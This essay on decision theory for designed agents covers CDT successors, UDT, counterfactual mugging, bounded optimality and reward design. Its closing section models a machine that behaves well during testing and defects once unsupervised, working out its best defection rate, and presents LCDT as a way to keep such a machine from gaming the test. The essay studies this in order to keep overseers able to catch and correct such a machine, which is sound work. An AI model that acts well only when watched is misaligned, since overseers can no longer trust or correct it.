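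Schwarz's account of binding in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* preserves CDT as a theory of choice. If you bind yourself to one-box before the forecast, your later self becomes an automaton that carries out your plan without making a decision of its own. Schwarz can therefore say that nobody can rationally decide to one-box, although a rational person might end up one-boxing.

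In McClennen's (1990) theory of resolute choice, the later act is a choice. A resolute person adopts the plan that looks best at the start, then thinks it rational to follow it through even where she would otherwise prefer to depart from it. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, has a similar view of ordinary decisions. A decision has rational authority over what you do later, but you remain in control when you act, rather than being forced by a mechanism the decision set off. Bermúdez (2010) sees a conflict of perspectives in resolute choice, because it looks compelling from one standpoint but could only guide an act from another. The man in the desert can see why he should be someone who pays, but once he is home he wants to know why he should pay now.

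The disagreement affects what a designer may build. If McClennen is right, a free reasoner who had made the promise would pay on arrival, so the free-choice requirement permits a machine that does the same. On Schwarz's view a free reasoner wouldn't pay, so the requirement forbids the machine. Yet Schwarz thinks a rational person should bind herself if she can, so the designer would be allowed to make herself into the kind of automaton she is forbidden to build.

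Meacham also describes cohesive decision theory, a rule that needs neither plans nor willpower. An agent who follows it performs the act she would have wanted to bind herself to, given her initial beliefs, before she had any evidence. Unlike a resolute chooser, she can follow this rule in a situation she never thought about beforehand. But a person who now follows CDT would have to replace her whole way of choosing to adopt it, and CDT recommends a somewhat different replacement.

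### What CDT would choose as its successor

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask what a program that follows CDT would turn itself into if it could rewrite its own code. In one of their examples, someone is going to copy the program, and the two copies will play a prisoner's dilemma once. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

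Suppose the program can rewrite itself before the copying. It is then in the same position as a designer who loads one program onto two machines. It will get 1 if it stays as it is and 2 if it rewrites itself to cooperate, so it gives up CDT, at least for this game. (This assumes that the copies can't tell which of them is the original. If they could, a selfish program would write a rule that made the copy cooperate and the original defect, and get 3.)

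Now suppose the program can rewrite itself only after the copying. Doing so can no longer affect the other copy, so the program calculates no benefit from it. The other copy reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1, like any pair of causal twins. The program's aims and payoffs are the same as before, and only the timing of the rewrite has changed.

Soares and Fallenstein generalize from this example. At any given time, CDT recommends that an agent permanently adopt a rule for choosing whatever looks best by the causal standards of that time. Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an entry on an online reference site, describes the result for Newcomb's problem. The new program takes one box if the predictor examined it, but takes both if she examined the original program and inferred from it what the new one would be like. Any further programs it writes will have the same cut-off, the moment when the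 first CDT agent made the change.

The cut-off depends more on what causes the forecast than on when it is made. Suppose a predictor makes her forecast next week but bases it entirely on a backup from last year. A change the program makes today does not affect the backup, so the successor will treat her forecast as already settled.

### Blackmail from an old copy

Soares and Fallenstein show how someone could exploit this gap in a case they call Retro Blackmail. A rich program trades on the stock market. A researcher has its original code and has written a virus that would cost him and the program $150 million each. Once he releases the virus, only a payment of $100 million from the program can stop it. He releases it only if he is confident that the program will pay.

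The program knows all this. After the researcher obtains the code but before he decides, the program can rewrite itself so that it will refuse to pay. The researcher knows this too. If the original code would make the change, he can work that out and will leave the program alone.

A program that follows CDT won't make the change. It treats the researcher's simulation of the original code as a separate agent whose choice it can't affect. If the simulation refuses to pay, the researcher won't release the virus, and the program gains nothing by changing. If the simulation pays, the researcher will release the virus, and a program that has committed to refusing will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. So the change can only do harm. The researcher predicts this reasoning, releases the virus and collects the payment.

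The program may even pay to stay as it is. If the program is certain that the simulation will keep paying, it expects the virus, and being unable to pay would cost it an extra $50 million. It would then pay $49 million to stop someone from reprogramming it to refuse.

An earlier chance to rewrite itself wouldn't help a CDT program. Even before the researcher obtained the code, the program would turn down the change if it expected him to use the original version. Choosing whole policies instead of single acts wouldn't be enough either. That would protect the program from an ordinary blackmailer, who responds to what it is like now, but it would still regard the simulation as independent of its choice. An FDT or UDT program would reason that the simulation runs the same code and will reach the same conclusion, so it would make the change, and there would be no virus. An evidential theorist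 who hadn't yet learned whether the virus was out would also make the change, because doing so would be evidence that the simulation had done the same.

The programmer who wrote the original code could have prevented all this by ordinary causal means. If she had included a refusal, the researcher would have found it in the code.

### Which correlations does the successor heed?

Some people say the successor follows FDT for correlations that arise after the change and CDT for those that arose before. In the 2019 discussion about whether CDT is self-effacing, the objector gave the example of a woman who switches from CDT to the successor on her 20th birthday. The following summer, she and her friends talk a lot and come to think alike about voting. According to the objector, she will take this similarity into account but ignore any that comes from growing up together and having the same teachers.

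The participant sympathetic to CDT doubted that the designer would heed either kind of similarity. If she changes only herself, her friends won't vote differently, so she gains nothing by making herself respond to how they vote.

The answer depends on why the friends agree. Suppose they vote as they do because they learned that summer how she now makes decisions. Then her change helped cause their votes, and she had a causal reason to adopt a rule that takes this into account. But if she and her friends merely read the same book, they would have voted the same way without her change. That correlation also came later, but she had no causal reason to take it into account. So the participant is right about most ordinary cases of people thinking alike, though the case of the twin who rewrites itself before the copying shows that the successor does take some correlations into account.

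In another online argument, someone suggested that a CDT program built only to make paperclips would hand over to a successor without any cut-off, because that successor would gain more resources and make more paperclips. This participant later admitted assuming that the predictor would examine the new program. In that case, a successor with the cut-off would earn just as much. If the predictor relied on the old program instead, a successor without the cut-off would leave $1,000 behind each time, a loss its predecessor could have avoided.

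### One commitment, made now

A 2026 online essay proposes that people drawn to FDT stop presenting it as a theory of rational choice. Everyone agrees that it can be good to commit yourself in advance, so you could make a single general commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to commit yourself to. The essay claims that this leads to the same acts as FDT. You don't have to believe that you can affect the past, or that each act is rational when you perform it. The rescued man might think paying is pointless but do it anyway, because his commitment covers the case.

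The essay calls the commitment tautologically good, but which commitment would have been good depends on when you make it and what others will respond to. A causal theorist who commits this morning has reason to cover only cases where her commitment can influence how others treat her, so she will choose the successor's policy, with its cut-off. In the comments on *Can you control the past*, someone imagines Alice, who proposes to commit to one-boxing right away, just by deciding to. The reply was that she would then one-box only if the predictor had based the forecast on her as she was after the change.

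The essay answers that this hardly matters for people, because nobody has been predicting people's earlier selves accurately enough to tell the two commitments apart. That is plausible for the man in the desert, whose face the driver reads on the spot, but less plausible for software, because someone can store the original version and run it again years later.

Schwarz raises another difficulty with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. You again face a transparent box with $1,000 and an opaque box, but now a demon has put $1 million in the opaque box only if she found that you would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone takes both boxes in this case, so those committed to one-boxing in the original problem get $1,000 and two-boxers get $1,001,000. If the forecasts are perfect and you will face each problem once, one-boxers earn $1,001,000 in total and two-boxers earn $1,002,000.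 You can't know which disposition is better until you know which problem you are more likely to face.

A commenter replied that situations like Newcomb's problem are common, because people often trust us for our character, while vengeful demons are rare. This supports being trustworthy, but Schwarz suspects that such situations look common only if we assume that people care about nothing but money or comfort. Real people also care about their integrity and doing the right thing, so a man who values his integrity may pay the driver without any new theory of choice.

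The essay also claims that people can make the commitment by resolve alone. Its example is telling yourself tonight to get up early tomorrow, which can get you up even if you don't feel like it in the morning. But someone who wants to sleep in usually still has a reason to get up, such as a train to catch, whereas in the toxin case no reason to drink is left by the afternoon.

Kavka allows one exception, which is that someone who took pride in never releasing herself from a promise to herself could win the million by making such a promise. The essay describes its commitment similarly, as a kind of loyalty to your past self. If so, the person has acquired a new aim, and she may be able to keep her commitment while following CDT. How much she will give up to keep it depends on how much she values the loyalty. If she values it at $5,000, she will pay the driver $1,000 and drink a toxin that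 costs her a day's wages, but she won't accept ruin. The essay concedes that it is an empirical question whether anyone could keep the commitment when her life was at stake, as in MacAskill's Bomb.

So resolve may work for many people in moderate cases, and few of us would want a friend who lacked it. But this isn't enough to show that a person can adopt FDT, because she would also have to keep the commitment in cases she had never considered, and however much she stood to lose.

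### What only an outside designer can build

Some designs are unavailable to a person only because of human psychology. She can't write an intention to drink the toxin into her own brain, but she could give herself that intention if she had a perfect drug or a reliable way to bind herself. A programmer can already write "refuse all threats" into a machine, and a person who could edit herself as easily could adopt the same policy.

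Timing is a different obstacle, because it remains even for an agent with unlimited power over itself. Meacham imagines a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes her forecast before the agent is born. A causal theorist who could bind herself to any choice would still take both boxes, because nothing she does can affect the forecast. For twin games, Newcomb's problem and blackmail, the table compares what such an agent would choose to install in herself with what a causal theorist would install when writing a machine's original code.

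| What the other party responds to | A CDT agent changing itself | A causal designer writing the original code |
|---|---|---|
| The agent as it is after the change | Cooperate, one-box, refuse | Cooperate, one-box, refuse |
| The agent's original code | Defect, two-box, pay | Cooperate, one-box, refuse |
| The designer's character before she began | Defect, two-box, pay | Defect, two-box, pay |

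The designer can build an algorithm in the second row that the agent would never install in itself, but she has no advantage in the third row because she too acts after the relevant information has arrived.

Whether the self-adoption requirement excludes the designs in the second row depends on how we read it. Suppose blackmailers judge both the designer and her machine by what they were originally like. If she asks whether she would adopt a policy of refusing blackmail today, she will say no, because it would come too late to deter anyone and might cost her a fortune. The requirement then forbids her to build the policy into the machine, where it would deter blackmailers. If she asks instead whether she would like to have been made with that policy, she can say yes and build it. But she is then imagining herself in the machine's position, with someone else choosing her policy when she is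 made. On that reading, the requirement excludes little that she would want to build for the machine's situation.

She also can't rely on the machine to correct its own decision algorithm. Soares and Fallenstein argue that even a sufficiently intelligent system, if it started with CDT, would repair only what looked like a fault by CDT's standards. It would learn to cooperate with copies made later, but it would continue to pay anyone who had kept its first version.

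## When is it worth building an agent that deliberates?

A machine that keeps paying an old blackmailer may have compared paying with refusing and chosen the option that looked better according to its own theory. Its designer could have done better by giving it a fixed instruction to refuse. The same-deliberation requirement would forbid that instruction, because the instruction leaves the machine no options to compare. To judge this requirement, we need to know what comparing options is good for.

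Yudkowsky once asked Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk to try to solve Newcomb's problem together. In 2009, Salamon outlined their findings at the start of *Decision Theory*, a series of online posts. She wrote only three of the planned posts, so parts of her argument exist only as an outline.

### A machine called Joe

Suppose you are designing a machine called Joe to go out into the world and earn money for you. You could give Joe the concepts of "could", "would" and "should", so that he lists the acts he could perform, estimates what he would get from each, and performs the one with the highest estimate. People do this, at least roughly, and so do chess programs. But Salamon points out that a thermostat does its job without listing alternatives. Joe will be deterministic however you build him, so it isn't obvious why considering alternatives should help.

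If we assume nothing about Joe's world, building an agent that deliberates might not help. Salamon notes that the best design could be a bundle of wires that happens to have useful physical effects. For example, a hot coil of wire will stop the pipes in a shed from freezing. A computer would also warm the shed, but it would do so just as well whatever it was calculating, even the digits of pi.

Salamon then supposes that the outcome can depend on Joe's acts and on the acts he would have performed on other inputs, but not on anything else about how Joe is built. She calls this the policy-equivalence assumption. Newcomb's problem fits it, but the predictor who rewards only the alphabetical rule violates it.

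Under Salamon's assumption, two algorithms with the same policy always earn the same, so the designer can choose among policies instead of algorithms. If π stands for a policy, π(i) for its act on input i and s for the state of the world, her problem becomes:

choose π to maximise Σᵢ Σₛ P(i, s | π) × U(π(i), s)

The designer could work out the best policy, π*, in advance and give Joe a table of its entries. Or she could build her own calculation into Joe, so that when input i arrives, he works out π* himself and then performs π*(i). The second option is no worse for her, because Joe's wiring doesn't matter.

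Joe then acts on the policy that his creator would have chosen for him, which is Salamon's description of UDT. To judge what would happen if he followed a policy, he also uses her estimate of what would happen if she built a machine with that policy. If she is a causal theorist who builds him before the forecast, he will take one box in Newcomb's problem.

Under this assumption, deliberation has no downside but also no benefit, because the table earns just as much. Salamon accepts this and expects deliberation to become worthwhile only once we account for limits on computing.

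Her argument also shows that the same-deliberation requirement is ambiguous. A causal theorist compares acts when she faces the boxes, but policies when she designs a machine. If Joe must compare acts as she does, he will take both boxes and usually miss the million. If he may compare policies, she can build him to follow UDT and he will usually get the million, but he will reason in a way that she would reject if she were in his place.

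### Dai's first statement of UDT

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) arrived at UDT by considering the choice from the position of an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm knows its own source code, S, and has an input, X, which contains all its memories and observations. It has to choose an output, Y. "Run S" doesn't tell it how to choose, because the question is what S should be.

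Dai treats the world as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. If S gives Y on input X, every part of the world that runs S on X will get Y. So will any part that runs a different program with the same outputs. The AI may not know which program the world is, so it has a list of candidates and a utility function over the ways they might run. Let E be one way in which all the candidates might run, and let P(E | Y) be its probability if S outputs Y on X. The AI's problem is:

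choose Y to maximise Σ P(E | Y) × U(E), summed over every E

Unusually, the AI never uses X to lower any candidate's probability. It ignores a candidate only if its own output makes no difference there.

In ordinary cases this gives the same results as learning from evidence. In one of Dai's examples, someone draws balls one at a time from an urn that starts with five red and five white. Before each draw, the AI states the probability of red and earns a score for accuracy. Its best strategy is to state the share of red among the remaining balls. In the sample run the first two balls are red, so the AI's forecast falls from 1/2 to 4/9 and then to 3/8, as it would if the AI updated after every draw.

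Dai acknowledges two large gaps in UDT. The AI needs a way to estimate the consequences of its output when it can't work out all the mathematics, and its programmer needs a way to translate human preferences into preferences about programs. The first version also chose an output for only one input at a time. A 2010 correction made it choose its whole policy at once, which can matter when outputs for different inputs have to be coordinated.

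### Counterfactual mugging

The best-known case in which UDT departs from both CDT and EDT comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A predictor who never lies tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she gives you $10,000, but only if she predicts that you would have paid her $100 on tails. If it lands tails, she asks you for the $100. She explains all this to you and says the coin landed tails. You will never see her again.

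If you pay now, you lose $100 and get nothing for it. But before the toss, someone disposed to pay could expect

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

while someone disposed to refuse could expect nothing. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* gives the standard verdicts, which are that you should refuse under CDT and EDT and pay under UDT. An evidential theorist refuses because she already knows that the coin landed tails, so her choice can't be good news about it.

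Versions of FDT also differ on this case. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Demski describes FDT as a framework whose versions may or may not update on what the agent has observed. He says the updating version is basically timeless decision theory and gets counterfactual mugging wrong.

Nesov notes that if you had known about the deal in advance, you could have signed a contract to lose $1,000 if you refused to pay, but in his story you hear about it too late. A designer who expects her machine to meet this predictor can still build it to pay, even if she thinks paying is irrational. The prediction need not be perfect. If it is right with probability p, a machine that pays averages p × $5,000 − $50 and a machine that refuses averages (1 − p) × $5,000, so the machine that pays does better whenever p is above 50.5%.

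One commenter invented a second predictor, "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused the first. If both predict perfectly and the machine will meet only one of them, a machine that would pay the first predictor does better only if the chance of meeting No-mega is below about 33%. Nesov replied that in his story the first predictor has already appeared. That is a fair reply for the person in the story, but a designer has to guess which predictor her machine is more likely to meet.

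Another commenter suggested an everyday version. A company has two lottery tickets left at $100 each, and one will win $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you with his own money. It loses, and he asks you for $100. Two people replied that they would pay him, and one pointed out that the ticket was worth $5,000 when Bob bought it. But others said you also have reason to stay on good terms with Bob and to encourage such favours. Nesov's story excludes such reasons, so our willingness to pay Bob gives little support to paying the predictor.

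### Designers with different theories

Joe acts on the policy his designer would have chosen, so what he does depends on her decision theory. Suppose the predictor made her prediction about Joe before the designer started work. Someone in the discussion of Dai's post worked out that a causal decision theorist would then build a Joe who refuses to pay. If the coin landed heads, programming him to pay won't bring in $10,000, because the prediction is already made. If it landed tails, the same program will lose $100. A designer who already followed UDT would treat the prediction as depending on her choice and build a Joe who pays.

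Dai considered a machine whose whole decision theory is "do what my creator would want me to do," which a commenter called "pass the buck" decision theory. The machine would imagine the lookup table its creator would have written with unlimited time and computing power, then output the entry for its current input.

Dai wanted such a rule because of a game in which two people each design an AI. Each AI first faces problems such as Newcomb's on its own, then the two play a single prisoner's dilemma without seeing each other's code. Dai thought the two people would defect if they played the prisoner's dilemma themselves, so each would want an AI that defects against the other but still takes one box in Newcomb's problem. The rule produces both acts without a special exception. A critic answered that the designers' own choices aren't independent, since both are looking for the smart thing to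 do and will probably reach the same conclusion. If so, they might prefer AIs that cooperate. The rule's recommendation therefore depends on an old dispute about how the designers themselves should choose.

This looks like the start of a regress. To find out which theory Joe should use, we ask which theory his designer uses, but to find out which theory she should use, we might ask what her designer would have given her, and so on. Salamon calls this regress non-vicious. Once we are told the designer's theory and Joe's environment, we can work out which theory she would build into him without first settling which theory she should use. Salamon proposes going through the theories one by one and asking when an agent with theory X would build an agent with theory Y.

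Her outline suggests that very different designers will give answers of the same form. As long as only the policy matters, a causal theorist is content to build a machine that acts on its creator's policy, and so is a designer who thinks her choice settles what everyone running her algorithm will do. The two machines can still act differently, because their creators would choose different policies.

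The regress is harmless for a designer, who has to start from the theory she already holds. It is more of a problem for someone who hopes that asking what to build will settle which theory is correct. The successors of a CDT agent all keep its cut-off, while a machine built by a UDT agent has none, and this difference remains however far we follow the regress.

### When the computation itself has effects

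Salamon's argument for putting the designer's reasoning inside Joe fails if his computing affects the outcome other than through his policy. For example, if the heat from Joe's processor matters as much as his acts, she thinks it may be a mistake to build him to consider options at all. She suggests this could become a serious limit in a distant future when machines compute close to the limits of physics, since the side effects of computing might then matter more relative to its results.

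More familiar cases involve other people. A designer whose machine will meet Tennenholtz's program should copy that program's text, even if she would prefer her machine to reason differently, because the program won't cooperate with a different text, even one with the same policy. Similarly, customers may trust a shop with a printed price list more than one whose program estimates what each of them would pay, even if both charge the same prices.

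Speed matters much more often. A robot that takes ten seconds to work out that it should brake will hit the wall, even though its answer was right. One commenter on Salamon's outline observed that a time limit is another way the choice of algorithm affects the outcome. This is a problem for Salamon's plan, which was to assume that only the policy matters and then use limits on computing to explain why deliberation is useful. Under those limits, deliberation also uses up scarce time and computation, so the designer can no longer install her own reasoning without a drawback.

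### Is there a sharp line between agents and other machines?

Salamon contrasted lookup tables and "non-agent-like jumbles of wires" with agents that consider options. Nesov objected that he saw no clear distinction. An agent is one kind of jumble of wires, and we can regard it as a highly compressed version of a lookup table with the same outputs.

Another participant defined an agent as an algorithm that evaluates several possible outputs and picks the one that best satisfies its preferences, so we have to look inside something to tell whether it is an agent. On this definition a planet isn't an agent, because nothing inside it compares possible orbits. A critic replied that the laws of physics describe what a planet would do in other circumstances, and that physical systems tend to minimize certain quantities, so we could say that a planet has alternatives and preferences too. The answer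 was that the same motion maximizes or minimizes many different functions, and nothing singles out one of them as the planet's preference.

This rules out planets, but some machines are harder to classify. Suppose a chess program plays whatever move its rules assign to the current position, without considering alternatives. Someone had to examine a great many games to find good rules, so the program still contains the results of earlier comparisons.

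A designer who accepts the same-deliberation requirement must say whether those earlier comparisons count. If they do, even a lookup table can meet the requirement, since she compared the options when she filled it in. If they don't, she can't give Joe the kind of habits and shortcuts she uses herself. Nesov is probably right that there is no sharp line here, but designs that compare options early still need different amounts of memory and time from designs that compare them late.

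### Why limited computing favours deliberation

Suppose Joe has 20 sensors, each of which reports yes or no. They can produce 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different inputs, so a full lookup table needs that many entries. If the designer's computer takes one second to find the best act for one input, filling the table will take 12 days. Joe may meet only 1,000 of these inputs in his working life. If he works out each answer when he needs it, all 1,000 will take him less than 17 minutes. With 40 sensors, the designer would need about 35,000 years, while Joe's 1,000 inputs could still take 17 minutes.

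Salamon makes the same point with chess. A program that considers its options while playing can concentrate on the current position, whereas a designer who chose its moves in advance would have to prepare for every position that might arise.

Deliberation can also help if the designer doesn't know what Joe will face. One commenter thought that a programmer can leave out deliberation only if she can list the possible acts in advance and program in the distinctions that matter. If Joe faces something that isn't in his table, the table gives him no guidance, but he has some basis for choosing if he can estimate the results of new acts.

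However, an agent that faces many possible inputs doesn't always need to deliberate. The mowing robot's 50% rule, for example, covers every possible forecast. If a designer knows a short rule that gives the right act every time, she needs neither a table nor a machine that compares options.

Deliberation may also save less work when predictors respond to Joe's policy. To find the best policy in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, Joe has to compare what he would get from the boxes in front of him and also work out how his response to a full box affects his chance of seeing one. In the worst case, every act on every input influences what other people do, so Joe has to solve his designer's whole problem before he first acts.

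### The best program a machine can run

The designer therefore needs to weigh the quality of Joe's decisions against the computing they take. Russell and Subramanian (1995) set out a way to do this in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They argue that perfect rationality is a poor goal for AI research, because a perfectly rational agent performs the best act at every instant, and real machines need time to work out which act that is. A program might instead be guaranteed to eventually find the act that was best when it started thinking, but a chess program of this kind could take 10⁵⁰ times too long. A machine could also try to choose the best way to think about each decision, but that choice takes time too.

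Their alternative is bounded optimality. A bounded-optimal agent runs the best program that its machine can run. Let M be the machine and L the set of programs it can run. Let p(E) be the probability that it will face environment E, and let V(l, M, E) be the utility of what happens in E when M runs program l. The designer's problem is:

choose l from L to maximise Σ p(E) × V(l, M, E), summed over every E

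In this model, an agent's behaviour includes what it does while it is still thinking, which is often nothing. A slow program and a fast one therefore behave differently even if they always reach the same answers. This lets the model account for the time limit that was a problem for Salamon's argument. It doesn't account for heat or for people who read the code, because in this model a program influences the world only through the machine's acts.

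The formula has no term for deliberation. Russell and Subramanian say that what matters first is what an agent does, "not necessarily what it thinks, or even whether it thinks at all". The same-deliberation requirement would remove some programs from L, which can never raise the highest value among those left. A designer might still want a machine that reasons as she does because she finds it easier to understand or repair, but those benefits count in the formula only if she includes them in V.

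Suppose Joe sorts parcels, and each correctly sorted parcel is worth $1. He could use a quick rule that uses only the first digit of the postcode, takes one second and is right 60% of the time. Or he could compare the whole address with every possible destination, which takes seven seconds and is right 90% of the time. If each second costs 6 cents, he earns an average of 60 − 6 = 54 cents a parcel with the quick rule and 90 − 42 = 48 cents with the full comparison. The full comparison is better only if a second costs less than 5 cents.

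Russell and Subramanian prove general results for simple machines that run such rules one after another. If each second reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount, the best program is the single rule with the highest quality after that reduction. If there is a known deadline, the best program is the single highest-quality rule that finishes in time.

When the deadline is uncertain, the most accurate rule can be worth less than a faster one, even if there is no penalty for time spent thinking. In one example, a machine can use one of three rules, which produce acts worth 0.2 after 2 seconds, 0.5 after 5 seconds and 0.7 after 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The 7-second rule finishes in time in 30% of cases, so its expected value is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The 5-second rule finishes in time in half the cases, so its expected value is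 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The designer can also let the machine run a quick rule first and keep thinking while time remains. Russell and Subramanian tested this in a simulation of a mail sorter, which has to read the postcode on each letter before the next one arrives. It could use neural networks that took between 1 and 40 seconds, with slower networks being more accurate. When letters came every ten seconds on average, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. The sequence's advantage grew as arrival times became less regular. The simulation assumed a relation between time and accuracy, so the 7% is only illustrative.

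If the designer doesn't know how much time her machine will have, she can write a program that prepares for a deadline after one second, then after two, four, eight and so on. Russell and Subramanian show that in their example, this program, run on a machine four times as fast, does at least as well as the best program for the actual deadlines does on the original machine. So a designer who can afford faster hardware can manage without knowing the deadlines.

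These results describe each rule only by its quality and running time, whether it compares every option or looks up an answer. The theory therefore gives no general preference for or against deliberation. Defining the best program is also much easier than finding it. Russell and Subramanian could construct it for short sequences of rules, but they didn't claim to know the best chess program for a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory.

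Limited computing power can even be an advantage, because it can make cooperation possible in a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds. Players with unlimited computing power always defect in this game. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Neyman about players that are finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states. If the number of states grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium in which the players almost always cooperate. In the simplest case, a machine with fewer states than there are rounds can't count to the last round, so it can't save its defection until then. Two designers who both insisted that their machines think through every round as carefully as they could themselves would lose this chance to cooperate.

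## Should a built agent share its designer's goals and beliefs?

A designer can gain from a machine that counts less well than she does, or from one whose goals and beliefs differ from hers. The self-adoption requirement often forbids her to build such a machine, because she wouldn't want to plan less far ahead, forget what she has seen, or work for several people at once.

Decision theorists and economists usually take as given who an agent is, what it wants and how it forms its beliefs. Conitzer (2019), in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that whoever builds an AI system has to choose all three.

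### Choosing an agent's goals, memory and beliefs

A designer can give an agent goals that differ from her own to win over customers, just as an owner can give her manager different goals to make a rival retreat. Conitzer cites an argument by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan that few people would buy a self-driving car that didn't put its occupants first. Suppose that in a year ordinary cars kill 10 people per 100,000 cars, impartial self-driving cars kill 2, and self-driving cars that favour their occupants kill 3. If 20% of drivers would switch to the impartial car, there will be 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 deaths per 100,000 cars. If 70% would switch to the one that favours its occupants, there will be 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 3 = 5.1. A designer who cares equally about everyone should then build the car that favours its occupants.

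A machine that works for several people may need goals that none of them holds. Conitzer suggests asking each person how many units of one thing are worth a unit of another, and then combining the answers. Suppose three officials are setting the priorities of a firefighting drone:

| | A house is worth | A barn is worth | So a house is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First official | 1 barn | 2 hectares of woodland | 2 hectares |
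| Second official | 2 barns | 1 hectare | 2 hectares |
| Third official | 3 barns | 3 hectares | 9 hectares |
| Median | 2 barns | 2 hectares | 2 hectares |

Each official's answers are consistent, but by the medians a house is worth two barns, a barn is worth two hectares, and a house is worth only two hectares instead of four. The designer needs a better way to combine the answers, and the values she ends up with may not match any official's.

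A designer also has to decide where one agent ends and another begins. A fleet of cars that share data and software updates could count as one agent or as thousands. Conitzer notes that the boundary can depend on the purpose, so that each car protects its own passengers but shares everything it learns. A designer can also erase a machine's memory whenever it starts to serve a new customer, though few people would accept that treatment for themselves. Erasing the memory protects the last customer's privacy, and we might say that she has built a series of agents.

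Forgetting makes it hard to say what the machine should believe. In one of Conitzer's examples, a car has an emergency system that takes over only in dangerous situations and keeps no record of them. Half the cars have careful drivers, who get into one such situation, and half have careless drivers, who get into two. When the system takes over, the probability that the driver is careful could be 1/2, because half the drivers are careful and every driver needs the system at least once. It could also be 1/3, because careful drivers account for one in three emergencies. Philosophers have debated this question for decades as the Sleeping Beauty problem.

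The designer may not need to decide whether the agent should share her goals and beliefs. Suppose that a car's driver is equally likely to be careless, with two emergencies, or careful, with one. Braking hard instead of gently gains $3 in each emergency with a careless driver and loses $4 with a careful one. Always braking hard gains an average of 0.5 × 2 × $3 − 0.5 × $4 = $1 per car, so the designer wants the system to do that. In an emergency, a system that follows CDT and assigns probability 1/3 to the driver being careful will expect to gain 2/3 × $3 − 1/3 × $4 = $0.67 from braking hard, and will do so. If it follows CDT and assigns probability 1/2, it will expect to lose $0.50 and will brake gently. But a system that follows EDT treats how it brakes now as evidence of how it brakes in the careless driver's other emergency. If it assigns probability 1/2, it will expect to gain 0.5 × $6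 − 0.5 × $4 = $1 and will brake hard.

Conitzer reports a proof by Briggs that, in one class of cases, both successful pairings are safe from sets of bets that together guarantee a loss. Conitzer has shown that an agent who follows EDT can be vulnerable to such bets in a slightly broader class. So the belief the machine should have depends partly on which decision theory it uses. A designer who is sure that the right answer is 1/2, but who has a CDT system to install, should give it the belief she thinks is mistaken.

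### A better goal for a limited agent

Giving an agent a different goal from its designer's can help even if there are no rivals, customers or gaps in memory. Suppose a farmer has a robot that spends two actions on each apple tree. It can gather fallen apples with both actions, earning $1 each time, or fetch a ladder and then pick $5 worth of apples from the top. If the robot's goal is to earn money and it looks only one action ahead, it will never fetch the ladder, because fetching it earns nothing, so it will make $2 a tree instead of $5.

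Now suppose the farmer programs the robot to value fetching the ladder as if it earned $2. The robot fetches the ladder, then picks the high apples, and she gets $5. She wouldn't want this goal for herself, since she can see two actions ahead and would fetch the ladder without it. But at a tree with no high apples, the robot will fetch the ladder twice and earn nothing. If a share h of the trees have high apples, the new goal earns her an average of $5 × h per tree, so it beats the old one only if h is above 40%.

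Singh, Lewis and Barto set out this problem in general terms in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). They study agents that learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as they can. Let R be the set of goals, or reward functions, that the designer could give an agent, let p(E) be the probability of environment E, and let F(r, E) be how well things go in E, by her standards, if the agent pursues r. Her problem is:

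choose r from R to maximise Σ p(E) × F(r, E), summed over every E

The designer's own goal is in R, so giving the agent the best goal in R can't be worse for her than giving it her own. Unlike the search for a bounded-optimal program, the search over R keeps the agent's learning method fixed and varies only its goal.

In one set of simulations, a computer tested many reward functions on agents in grid worlds. In one world, an agent was scored only on how long it spent not hungry, but it couldn't eat while thirsty. The reward functions that produced the highest scores depended on thirst as well as hunger. In another world, the agent had to open boxes to reach food, and in one version no food appeared until halfway through its life. The best reward function made opening boxes rewarding from the start, so the agent already had the habit when the food arrived.

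Sorg, Singh and Lewis traced the benefit to the agent's limitations in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010). An agent may do better with a goal other than its designer's if, for example, it can't plan far ahead. Without such limits, the benefit disappears. If the farmer's robot planned two actions ahead, it would fetch the ladder exactly when there were high apples, and no change to its goal could improve on that. So a designer has less reason to give a machine a substitute goal as its planning improves, at least if nobody else is responding to what the goal is.

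### An agent that reasons as if it influenced nobody

A designer might also want to leave something out of a capable machine's reasoning because she doesn't trust its goals. Suppose a machine is tested and, if it passes, works unsupervised, but it can never tell which stage it is in. It can cooperate or defect at each stage. If it defects during the test, it gets a payoff of 1 and the run ends. If it cooperates, it gets nothing yet and moves on to unsupervised work, where it gets 4 for defecting and 0 for cooperating.

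A machine that always defects earns 1. One that defects with probability p earns an average of p + (1 − p) × p × 4, which peaks at about 1.56 when p is 5/8. So a machine that plans for the highest payoff will sometimes pass the test and defect afterward. Its designer would rather it always defected, because she could then catch it in the test and correct it.

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, an online post from 2021, proposes a decision theory that would have this effect. A CDT agent predicts the results of each option using a causal model, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Under LCDT, or "lonely" CDT, the agent cuts the last arrow in every path that leads from its decision to anyone else's decision, or to a later decision of its own. It then predicts those decisions from the probabilities it gave its own options beforehand. The agent therefore reasons as if nothing it does now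 could change what any agent will do.

In the test, this machine treats the overseer's reaction as fixed, so it calculates no benefit from behaving well. In unsupervised work, it calculates that defecting yields a payoff of 4. Since it can't tell the stages apart, it always defects, and the designer catches it.

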